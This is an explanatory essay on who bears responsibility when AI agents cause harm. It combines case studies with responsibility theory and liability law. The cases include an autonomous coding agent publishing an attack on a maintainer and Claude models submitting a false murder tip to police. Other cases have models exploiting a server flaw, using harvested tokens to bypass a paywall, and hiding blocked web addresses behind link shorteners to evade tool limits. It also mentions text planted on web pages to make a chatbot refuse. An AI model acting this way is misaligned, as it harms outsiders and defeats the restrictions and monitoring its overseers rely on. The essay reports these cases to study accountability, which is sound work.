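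This pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, since few people work for 59 hours without sleep. Shambaugh took it as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent decided to write the post on its own, because GitHub doesn't record the owner's instructions to the agent. Someone could have typed "write something about this guy" in the seventh hour without changing the pattern.

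The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, and he published their account in a follow-up post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They denied telling it to attack Shambaugh or reading its post before it went up. They said they gave it little guidance, and when it reported a comment from someone, they usually told it to respond without asking them.

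The personality file that the operator supplied described the agent as a "scientific programming God". The instructions were to have strong opinions, champion free speech, not back down when it was right, not let people intimidate it, and not be an asshole. None of them called for publishing attacks on people, but a model with these instructions might easily treat a rejected code change as a fight. The operator could not say which lines they had written and which the agent had added.

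| Explanation | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered the attack | The operator could message the agent at any time, and only they could know what they had told it | No message ordering the attack has become public, and the operator denies sending one |
| The agent decided on it, influenced by its personality file | Round-the-clock activity, combative lines in the file, an operator who told it to handle replies itself | The file and the description of the operator's role both come from the operator |
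| A person wrote the post in the agent's name | A person with access to the account could have done so | The attack came in the middle of a long automated run |

The second explanation fits the evidence best, though not by enough to rule out the first. Shambaugh thought the choice between them mattered less than people assumed, since either harassment had become easy and untraceable or software had started it unprompted. But the difference matters a great deal for the operator, because ordering an attack is much worse than carelessly leaving an agent unsupervised.

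An investigator could help explain the attack by rerunning the agent with the personality file as it stood that day, showing it the rejection, and counting how often it wrote an attack with and without the combative lines. But the operator had switched among models from several providers, so each provider would have, at most, the requests sent to its own models. The investigator would first need the operator's records to find out which model wrote the post. Even a high rate of attacks in the reruns would not rule out that someone had ordered this one.

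The agent's own account, in a GitHub comment, was no help. It said that an operator had told it after the incident to stop wasting effort on arguments, but it also claimed to have deployed itself. Shambaugh advised against giving the comment much weight. Other evidence was also contaminated. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew an article about the case after its reporter used AI that made up quotes from Shambaugh. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research the case, many stopped partway. He blamed their safety filters, but commenters on his blog pointed out that people had filled the agent's pages with a string of text that makes Claude refuse to continue.

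### A false murder tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several kinds of unwanted behavior on real websites. One model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. On July 18, at 11:27 p.m., the model filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It asked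 the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later. Most reports say it told the police on October 7, although a note in its own report gives October 8. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

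Those records independently confirm that the tip existed, but they could not show why the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) notes that the police were relaying Anthropic's own account when they explained the tip to the press.

Anthropic pointed to the gap in its instructions and said that the model appeared to have been producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. That seems likely, because the tip had no evident purpose beyond completing the exercise. But a person given the same prohibitions would be unlikely to think it was fine to invent a witness statement for the police. Under Anthropic's constitution, too, Claude should consider harm to outsiders even when its instructions don't mention it. The missing rule and the model's poor judgment were probably both necessary for this to happen. Anthropic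 could test this by rerunning the task on a copy of the page, with and without a ban on submitting forms, and by giving the original instructions to other models.

### Working around restrictions

Anthropic attributed most of the behaviors in the report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. This explanation doesn't fit the police tip well, since nothing had blocked the model there, but it fits other cases much better.

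In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, and used it to copy the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and exploited it to run commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map.

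Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also got around limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026). They passed addresses through a link-shortening service, which hid the parts that the tool would have blocked. This also makes investigation harder, because a log that stores only the address the agent requested would show a harmless-looking short link, not the page it led to.

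Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems, but some names became public anyway. The report describes Mythos 5 obtaining a token from a state agency's dashboard during a researcher's statistics project and querying data that normally costs money. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) relays late-October news reports of what is apparently the same case. An old version of the Georgia agency's website issued tokens to visitors, and Claude requested one without being told to. Georgia officials agreed that the model had bypassed a paywall, and Anthropic said the model had not touched voter registrations or individual records.

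The New York Times, citing two people with knowledge of the incidents, reported that Anthropic's agents had also filled out 20 visa applications on the U.S. State Department's website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one dates from May and 19 from August, and that nobody had processed any of them when the problem came to light. The August applications came after Anthropic had started reviewing its transcripts in July.

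Anthropic's September assessment of the intrusions during cybersecurity tests describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, of which a first automated pass selected 9.2 million for a second review by Claude. The search targeted intrusions and may not have covered the run with the police tip. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some with internet access, and Anthropic noticed them only while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. With this many transcripts, an agent's action can be fully logged and still go unnoticed for months because nobody has searched for that kind of action.

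Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, and it is changing its training. Because Anthropic is changing the environment, the monitoring and the training together, a later fall in incidents will not show which was the main problem.

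### Who explained what, and who could check

| Case | Layer blamed | First public explanation | Who held the key records | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | xAI | xAI | The replies |
| Grok, July 2025 | Users' prompts, then old instructions in the system prompt | Musk, then xAI | xAI | The replies and the repaired prompt |
| Grok 4's searches | The model's reasoning | Outside users | xAI, for the training | The searches and the changes to the prompt |
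| MJ Rathbun | Personality file or the operator's orders | Shambaugh, the target | The operator, with fragments at several providers | Activity on GitHub |
| False police tip | Incomplete instructions | Anthropic | Anthropic | The tip itself |

In three of the five cases, the first explanation came from the company under scrutiny or its owner. These explanations could still be right. xAI and Anthropic both blamed their own instructions, and Anthropic volunteered an incident that the police had not noticed. But a company has a reason to prefer blaming a prompt to blaming training, because a faulty prompt can be replaced in an afternoon, whereas a fault in training raises doubts about every product that uses the model.

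First explanations also change. xAI replaced Musk's explanation within three days, and Anthropic withdrew its July account of the cybersecurity intrusions in September after further experiments. Anthropic has warned that its view of the October cases may change too. xAI's May explanation still stands, but that is weak evidence that it is correct, because nobody outside the company has been able to test it.

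The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos 5, so it had transcripts of the unsanctioned actions, and it published its account on August 4. Anthropic published its assessment on October 23, alongside a further report from the institute. Readers could compare the two organizations' analyses of the same runs, which disagreed about why newer models behaved better.

Such arrangements are rare. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organization that works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires companies to disclose incidents. With disclosure, the Philadelphia police would have learned about the tip sooner. To check Anthropic's explanation of the tip, an outsider would also need the full transcript and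 permission to rerun the model.

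## Who is responsible when many people shaped an action?

Suppose an outsider did get the travel agent's full transcript and permission to rerun the model. They might find that five parties contributed to the email. The model developer trained a model that tends to send documents without asking. At the travel firm, the head of customer service approved the sentence about not involving staff, an engineer let the email tool send without approval, and an employee left an outdated group code in the booking system. The organizer asked for "the whole group's bookings". None of them meant to reveal where the ninth passenger was staying, and each did something fairly ordinary.

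### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually blame whoever is in charge or the organization as a whole, but Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility.

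*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) argues that leaders can "take responsibility" in public without suffering any consequences, and that if only the organization is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. The travel firm's chief executive, for example, could apologize to the passenger without anyone learning who had set up the email tool.

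Thompson would judge individuals instead, by asking whether a person's act or omission helped cause the outcome and whether that person acted out of ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson rejects the excuse that "someone else would have done it." This is often true in organizations, where people are replaceable, but if it excuses one person it also excuses the replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other act that was enough to produce it.

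Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without foreseeing that exact mistake, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The head of customer service could not have known about a quarrel in a walking group, but a competent manager should expect that an agent that has to finish its work without staff will sooner or later send a document to the wrong person.

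People who say they had no choice usually disliked the choices they had. The travel firm may have had to spend less on customer service, but it could still have paid for a check on outgoing attachments.

Describing the outcome precisely also helps. It is hard to name the person who caused "a privacy breach" but easy to find out who let the email tool send without approval. Different people may then be responsible for different parts of what happened. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think it is too quick to conclude that responsibility is missing "in principle" when several people act together. Thompson agrees that investigators can find more responsible individuals than they usually do, but concedes that the harm can be greater than everyone's combined blame. In the travel case, several small lapses revealed a person's location to someone they had fallen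 out with, which is worse than any one of the lapses seems by itself.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that make it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm done by computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, concludes that machine learning has made all four worse.

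Machine learning has increased the number of people who shape a system's actions, because different people may choose the data, train the model, evaluate it and monitor it in use. A company can also build on a pretrained model that many other people helped make. The travel firm did this, and it isn't obvious whose job it was to decide whether a general-purpose model was fit to email personal documents unsupervised.

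If an agent ignores its instructions 2% of the time, someone decided that this error rate was acceptable for this use, and that person can be asked to defend the decision. The model developer could still dismiss each failure as inevitable. Programmers have long described bugs this way, as if nobody were at fault for them, and the description is more plausible for machine learning, which is statistical and always makes some errors. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, developers promise that a skin cancer detector will be 94% accurate. If it is, they can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they expected.

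Blaming the computer treats it as a moral agent. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death but intends nothing. Unlike a bullet, an AI agent selects among actions, but saying "the agent did it" still ends the inquiry before it identifies a responsible person. Companies can also scapegoat users, as Cooper and colleagues think happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Musk followed the same pattern when he initially put part of the blame for Grok's antisemitic posts on users' prompts.

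These excuses are especially effective together. If critics don't accept that a system performed within its expected error rate, its developers can call the particular error a bug. If critics don't accept that either, the developers can go back to citing the error rate.

Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong rights over their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Some refuse independent audits by citing trade secrets. The vendor system message in the travel case raises a similar problem, because the developer controls the message and the firm cannot read it, yet the firm has to answer to the passenger.

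The barriers can be weakened. Cooper and colleagues point out that many computer scientists treated discrimination by algorithms as a fault and worked on correcting it, though they could have dismissed it as an unavoidable property of the data. Developers could likewise treat an agent's failure to ask before acting as a fault to correct.

### Four kinds of responsibility

People who disagree about who was responsible for an accident may be answering different questions. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) builds on legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between causal, moral, role-based and legal responsibility. The table leaves out legal responsibility, which has its own rules, and adds Thompson's forward-looking kind.

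| Kind | Question | Answer in the travel case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whose act or omission helped bring about the email? | Possibly all five parties, depending on the reruns |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | The head of customer service, if a colleague had warned about misdirected documents |
| Role-based | Whose job was it to prevent this? | Whoever had to keep group codes up to date or approve the prompt |
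| Forward-looking | Who should stop it from happening again? | Someone with authority over the email tool, even if they joined the firm last week |

A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. In the invented reruns, replacing the organizer's wording cut the disclosure rate from 60% to 10%, so the organizer's causal contribution was large. But the organizer had no duty to maintain the firm's records and could reasonably have assumed that the firm had removed the passenger from the group.

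The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain itself to another, called the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose penalties. Cooper and colleagues conclude from this that any system of accountability has to specify who must answer, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. In the travel case, it would be easy to forget that the firm must answer to the passenger, who took no part in the conversation. The passenger has no transcript, so they can hold the firm to account only if they, or a regulator acting for them, can demand one.

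Thompson proposes appointing particular people to find flaws in an organization's structure and get them corrected. If they neglect this, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster, even if many others contributed to it. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine. A model developer's safety staff know its systems best but depend on it for their salaries, whereas an outside evaluator with eight weeks of access doesn't depend on the developer for a salary but knows the systems less well.

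Looking forward doesn't remove the need to examine what individuals did. The 9/11 Commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, which Thompson thinks made its report a worse guide for later officials. Ryan and colleagues stress the value of a "just culture", in which people can report incidents without fear of blame. The two aims conflict somewhat. The employee who left the old group code in place is more likely to admit it if nobody will be punished, but the firm still needs to find out whether updating codes was that employee's job, someone else's or nobody's.

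### Do AI agents leave a responsibility gap?

The problem of many hands arises when there are too many candidates for blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave none at all, which he called a responsibility gap. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* and *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* present it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

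1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if that person could, to some extent, predict and control it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently predict or control some of the things that a learning machine does.
3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot bear the blame either.
4. For some harms, therefore, there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

Society must then either give up such machines or accept the gap, as Krook summarizes Matthias's conclusion.

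Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible for a target they did not choose, provided that they disclosed the weapon's limits.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because the order to use the weapon did not determine its target.
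4. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's first premise comes from the ethics of war, and few people would apply it to booking systems. The next three premises fit the travel case more easily, with the model developer in the programmer's role and the firm in the commander's.

According to *Find the Gap*, Matthias's second premise concerned machines that both act without close supervision and adapt to their surroundings. The travel agent acted without supervision, but its weights were fixed, so the firm could have tested the same model beforehand with the same prompt. At a disclosure rate of 60%, five trial runs with an outdated group code would have had a probability of 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, of revealing the problem. At a rate of 2%, the probability would have been only about 10%. A gap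 is more plausible for rare behavior, or for situations that nobody would have thought to test.

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow, made by the philosopher Sven Nyholm in 2018, is that such machines work in collaboration with people who set the goals, supervise the work and can stop it, so responsibility falls on those people. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* also holds that responsibility remains human, and that gaps come from the way people structure delegation. This reply is convincing when someone is supervising. In the travel case, though, the agent sent the email five seconds after the organizer's request, before anyone at the firm could have intervened. The reply also leaves open which of the people involved is responsible, so the problem of many hands remains.

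Another reply is that whoever chose to use the machine is responsible. A firm that cannot predict what its agent will do generally knows this and deploys the agent anyway. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) consider this argument in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* and object that people's responsibility for the tools or human agents they choose is not absolute, but depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took.

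That objection is weak in the travel firm's case, because sending a document to the wrong customer is one of the most familiar mistakes in office work. It is more persuasive in the case of MJ Rathbun, the coding agent that published an attack on a volunteer. Few people who set up a coding agent in early 2026 would have expected that, although anyone who sets one up now has been warned. Each publicized incident makes similar ones easier to foresee, which weakens the case for a responsibility gap.

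Responsibility also depends on who set the agent's attitude to risk, not only on who chose to deploy it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) contrasts an agent that copies its user's attitude to risk with one whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. This attitude partly determines how readily an agent asks before it sends a document. The travel firm should bear more of the responsibility if it could adjust this setting and chose speed, while the developer should bear more if it fixed the setting in training.

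A third reply is to assign duties before anything goes wrong. Ryan and colleagues map who must do which task during a system's development and use, then look for tasks that have no owner or conflict with each other. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes naming an owner for each of six functions, including checking that a model is safe for its intended use, verifying its output and detecting harm. If the travel firm had made someone responsible for checking recipients, it could ask that person to explain the ninth itinerary, even though nobody had predicted it.

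Assigning duties makes it clear who must answer for an action, but blaming that person isn't always fair. Ryan and colleagues warn of the "liability sink", a human operator who absorbs the blame for output they did not create and may not understand. An employee who had to approve 500 emails a day would be in this position. Anyone given a duty should therefore have enough time, information and authority to carry it out.

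Some philosophers doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Christian List has suggested that an AI system might itself properly bear responsibility, as an organization can. Krook finds it impractical to hold agents responsible for crimes. Holding the travel agent responsible would be of little use to the passenger, since the agent has no money to pay compensation and cannot reorganize the firm.

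*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* distinguishes gaps in culpability, where it is hard to blame anyone fairly, from gaps in accountability, where it is hard to trace or explain what happened. Matthias's argument is about culpability, and the replies to it narrow that gap but don't fully close it. Gaps in accountability are easier to avoid, because a firm can keep records and decide in advance who will answer for each part of its system.

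### A number for responsibility

Computer scientists have tried to measure part of this. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility, an idea they first published in 2003. If an act helped cause an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. An act that did not help cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

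Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five votes had gone to the opponent instead, the count would have been 6–5 and each of the six remaining votes would have been decisive. So k, the smallest number of other votes that must change to make a voter's choice decisive, is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 for each voter in the majority and their degree is 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

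The measure handles redundant instructions better than removing them one at a time does. If either of two sentences would be enough to keep the agent from involving staff, each gets a degree of 1/2, because it would become decisive after one other change, the removal of the other sentence. If the disclosure needed the firm's sentence, the organizer's wording and the outdated code together, each has a degree of 1. Unlike Shapley values, these degrees are not shares of a total, so they cannot be used to divide a bill among the parties.

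The degree of responsibility depends on which changes the investigator considers possible. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both support the winner. If the first voter could have split the 1,000 votes evenly, the single vote would then have been decisive, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the 1,000 votes can't be split, the single vote could never have mattered, and the second voter's degree is 0.

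The degree of responsibility also does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and no marksman knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

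Suppose the head of customer service thought the sentence about staff had a 1% chance of being decisive in a disclosure and no chance of contributing in any other way. The manager's degree of blame would be 0.01. If a colleague's warning should have raised that estimate to 30%, the degree of blame would be 0.3. An investigator could defend either figure, depending on whether the standard is what the manager believed or should have believed.

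Neither measure includes duty, so the employee who was supposed to update the code can have the same degree of responsibility as the organizer who had no such task. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately exclude intentions and alternative actions, so the measures don't reflect how easily each person could have prevented the harm. The organizer and the developer are each counted as making one change, even though the organizer could have added a few words to the request and the developer might have had to retrain a model.

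A firm could lower each person's degree of responsibility by adding people. Suppose nine managers all approve an email without reading it, and one approval is enough to send it. Eight would have to withhold approval before the ninth became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/9. If the email had needed all nine approvals, each would have a degree of 1, though the managers were equally careless in both cases. The degree therefore helps describe how a result depended on several causes, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much anyone is to blame.

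### Why obedience does not settle blame

The instruction hierarchy suggests a simple rule. If the model obeyed the hierarchy, the blame falls on whoever wrote the instruction that prevailed, and if it disobeyed, the blame falls on the model developer, whose job was to train it to obey. Applying the rule would require only the prompt and the output, and it gives sensible results in clear cases. If the travel firm had ordered its agent to send every record with a matching group code to anyone who asked, the firm would deserve the blame when the agent did so. If the firm had clearly forbidden this and the agent did it anyway, the developer would have to account for the failure.

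In the actual case, the rule doesn't settle who is responsible, because the developer's instruction to protect personal data is vague. If the instruction is read strictly, the agent disobeyed it, and the developer is to blame for the disobedience. If it is read leniently, all three instructions were compatible, so none prevailed over another. The developer wrote the instruction, and it would be odd if its vagueness could shift the blame to someone else.

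Instructions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. In the invented reruns, the firm's sentence and the organizer's wording each did little harm alone, but together they led to a disclosure in most runs. Neither the firm nor the organizer could see what the other would write. Reed and colleagues describe the same problem in AI supply chains, where a risk may come from how several companies' technologies interact and appear only once a system is in use. But the firm could have tested its sentence with different requests, which is a reason to hold it more responsible than the organizer, regardless of whose instruction ranked higher.

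Some harms don't come from an authorized instruction. The outdated group code was false information, not an instruction, so the rule doesn't cover the employee who left it there. If an attacker plants an instruction in a web page and an agent follows it, the agent has disobeyed the hierarchy, so the rule puts all the blame on the developer and none on the attacker.

Deployers would also have little reason to be careful. McCauley and colleagues found that models often disobey a ban on calling any tool. Under the rule, a firm that knew this could write "do not use any tools" instead of removing the tools, and the developer alone would be blamed when the agent used one.

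A more basic objection is that one of the parties designed the order. Suppose the travel firm's model came from OpenAI and the organizer had added "send everything now and don't check with me". Before OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, an agent that complied would have broken the root rule about side effects, and OpenAI, as the developer, would have been to blame. Users can now override that rule, so the organizer would be to blame, even though the agent's conduct and the passenger's loss would be the same. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, but a developer should not be able to reduce its responsibility by editing its own document.

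Whether the agent obeyed an instruction is still useful evidence, particularly if the instruction was clear and whoever wrote it could foresee the effect. But an investigator also has to ask what each party could have known, what it could have prevented and what its job was.

| Party | Could it have foreseen this kind of harm? | Could it have prevented it? | Was that its job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes in general, but not how this firm uses group codes | Partly, by training the model to ask more often | Partly, since it sold the model for use in agents |
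| Head of customer service | Yes | Yes, by testing the sentence before approving it | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes, by requiring a check of recipients | Yes, unless someone had overruled the engineer |
| Employee | Perhaps not, if nobody had explained that an agent relied on the codes | Yes, by updating the code | Only if the firm had assigned the task |
| Organizer | Hardly | Yes, by naming the travelers | No |

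On these assumptions, the people who ran the travel firm's system bear most of the responsibility, whether or not the model obeyed the hierarchy. The developer would bear more of it if it had penalized the model for asking questions and hidden this from its customers.

### How a supply chain can spread responsibility

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that companies divide the work behind AI products partly to their own advantage, and not only because of how people build software. They describe these products as the work of chains of companies linked by flows of data. For example, a university may buy exam-monitoring software from a company that has repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service. If that service performs poorly on some groups of people, so will the monitoring software. A student whom it fails to recognize would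 complain to the university, which is two steps away from Amazon.

Companies often can't see more than a step or two along the chain, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. The chain may also differ from one use to the next, because one service's output can determine which service receives the data next. Sometimes nobody can tell who took part until the result is known. An agent that picks its own tools makes these problems worse.

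Power in the chain is also uneven. A small firm may rely on a model developer for its whole product, while the developer barely depends on any one of its many customers. Large providers run the models on their own computers and usually offer small customers a standard contract. According to Cobbe and colleagues, providers use this position to increase their control and commercial advantage while minimizing their legal risk and accountability. They may also extend their supply chains across borders to take advantage of differences in the law.

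Long chains also form for innocent reasons. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that few organizations can afford the data, computing power and expertise needed to train an advanced model, so most have to rent one. It is also hard to test how often companies arrange chains to avoid responsibility. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about relationships between the organizations in real chains.

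Investigators can look for signs that one party has shifted responsibility to another, without proving a motive, by comparing who controls each part of the system with who has agreed to answer for it. Suppose the travel firm's contract lets the developer change the model and the vendor system message without notice, but makes the firm responsible for everything the agent sends. The developer would keep the power to change the agent's behavior while passing responsibility for that behavior to the firm.

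Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would keep primary responsibility with the company that uses an AI system in a regulated activity. They would also hold suppliers responsible according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In the travel case, the firm would be answerable to the passenger, and the developer would have a reason to disclose what it knows about when its models fail to ask.

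## How does the law divide liability for an agent's action?

To sue over the misdirected email, the passenger who left the walking group needs a legal claim against a particular company or person, not "the system" behind it. The same email could support several claims. Negligence requires proof of carelessness, product liability requires a defect, and breach of contract requires a broken promise. Agency law holds people responsible for what others do on their behalf, but it fits AI agents badly.

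### The EU's roles and the laboratories' terms

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to three main roles, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) applies to agents. They are the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system built on it, which may be a different company, and the deployer, which uses that system under its own authority. These names differ from the ones OpenAI and Anthropic use.

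| Party in the travel case | Laboratories' term | Probable role under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI and Anthropic use their own names | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Travel firm, which built the agent and uses it | "Developer" (OpenAI), "operator" (Anthropic) | Provider and deployer of an AI system |
| Organizer | "User" | None, because the firm runs the agent |
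| Mail company | None | None |

If the travel firm had bought a finished agent from a software company, it would be only a deployer. Under Article 25(2), which the EU amended this year, it would become the provider if it changed the agent's intended purpose so that the agent became high-risk. Using the agent to screen job applicants would be such a change, but editing its prompt to keep staff out of customer requests would not.

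The original supplier would then have to give the firm technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and failure modes, and provide some access for testing. It would owe none of this if it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses. Suppliers therefore have a reason to write such exclusions. But under the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a disclaimer alone will not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the supplier's other documents suggest that high-risk uses are feasible.

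Companies that make tools for agents mostly fall outside these roles. The mail company in the travel case provides neither a model nor an AI system, although the agent could not have disclosed anything without its service. For high-risk systems, the Act relies on contracts between the system's provider and its suppliers. The EU's AI Office may draft voluntary terms for these contracts, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this approach will produce the information and technical cooperation needed to govern agents.

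The Act also gives the passenger no right to sue. Authorities can investigate a company, fine it or order a system off the market, but anyone who wants compensation has to rely on other law.

### What a negligence claim must prove

A person is liable for negligence if they fail to take reasonable care and so harm someone to whom they owed that care. The California Legislature has made everyone responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". The claimant normally has to prove each part of the claim on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely true than not.

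What the passenger would have to prove differs from layer to layer.

| Layer | What the passenger would have to prove | Who holds most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer should have known that the model sends documents without asking, and reasonable training or a warning would have prevented the email | Model developer |
| Vendor system message | The developer worded it carelessly, and a clearer message would have prevented the email | Model developer |
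| Firm's configuration | A careful firm would have tested the sentence about staff or required a check of recipients | Travel firm |
| Organizer's request | The organizer owed the passenger a duty to word the request more carefully | Organizer and travel firm |
| Outside content | Someone had a duty to keep the group codes up to date and neglected it | Travel firm |

The passenger's most promising claim is about the firm's configuration, because the firm could hardly argue that a misdirected document was unforeseeable, and checking recipients is an ordinary precaution. A claim about training would be much harder to win. The passenger would have to persuade a court that the developer owed a duty to a stranger, then show what a reasonable developer would have done differently in a process that few outsiders have seen.

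Resampling could help prove causation. In the invented reruns, the firm's sentence was necessary in at least 92% of the disclosures, well above the "more likely than not" standard. The organizer's wording was necessary in at least 83%, but this would not excuse the firm, because a harm can have more than one legal cause. If the sentence had a much weaker effect, the reruns alone might not settle causation, and the passenger, who has the burden of proof, might lose. A judge might also hesitate to treat a rate from simulated emails as proof about a real email.

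### A refund from Air Canada

One decided case shows that a claim may need little tracing. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's policy, which excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

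Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

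Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and nobody established why it gave the wrong answer. Rivers did not need to know whether the error came from training, a prompt or an outdated document. A customer misled by a company's chatbot may therefore be able to recover damages from the company without showing which of these caused the error. If a supplier caused it, the company can take that up with the supplier.

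Air Canada relied on terms in its contract with passengers but did not supply the relevant text, so it failed to prove that defense. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, although it was in the best position to know. Rivers drew an adverse inference, which means assuming that a party left out evidence because it would not have helped its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight before taxes and charges.

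The decision does not bind courts, and it only partly fits the travel case. Moffatt relied on a false statement, but the passenger who left the walking group never communicated with the agent or relied on anything it wrote. That passenger would need a different claim, such as ordinary negligence or breach of their own contract with the firm.

### California rules out one defense

California has since passed a law barring a defense much like Air Canada's. The governor signed Assembly Bill 316 in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. In the travel case, both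 the developer and the firm would lose this defense, and so might the organizer.

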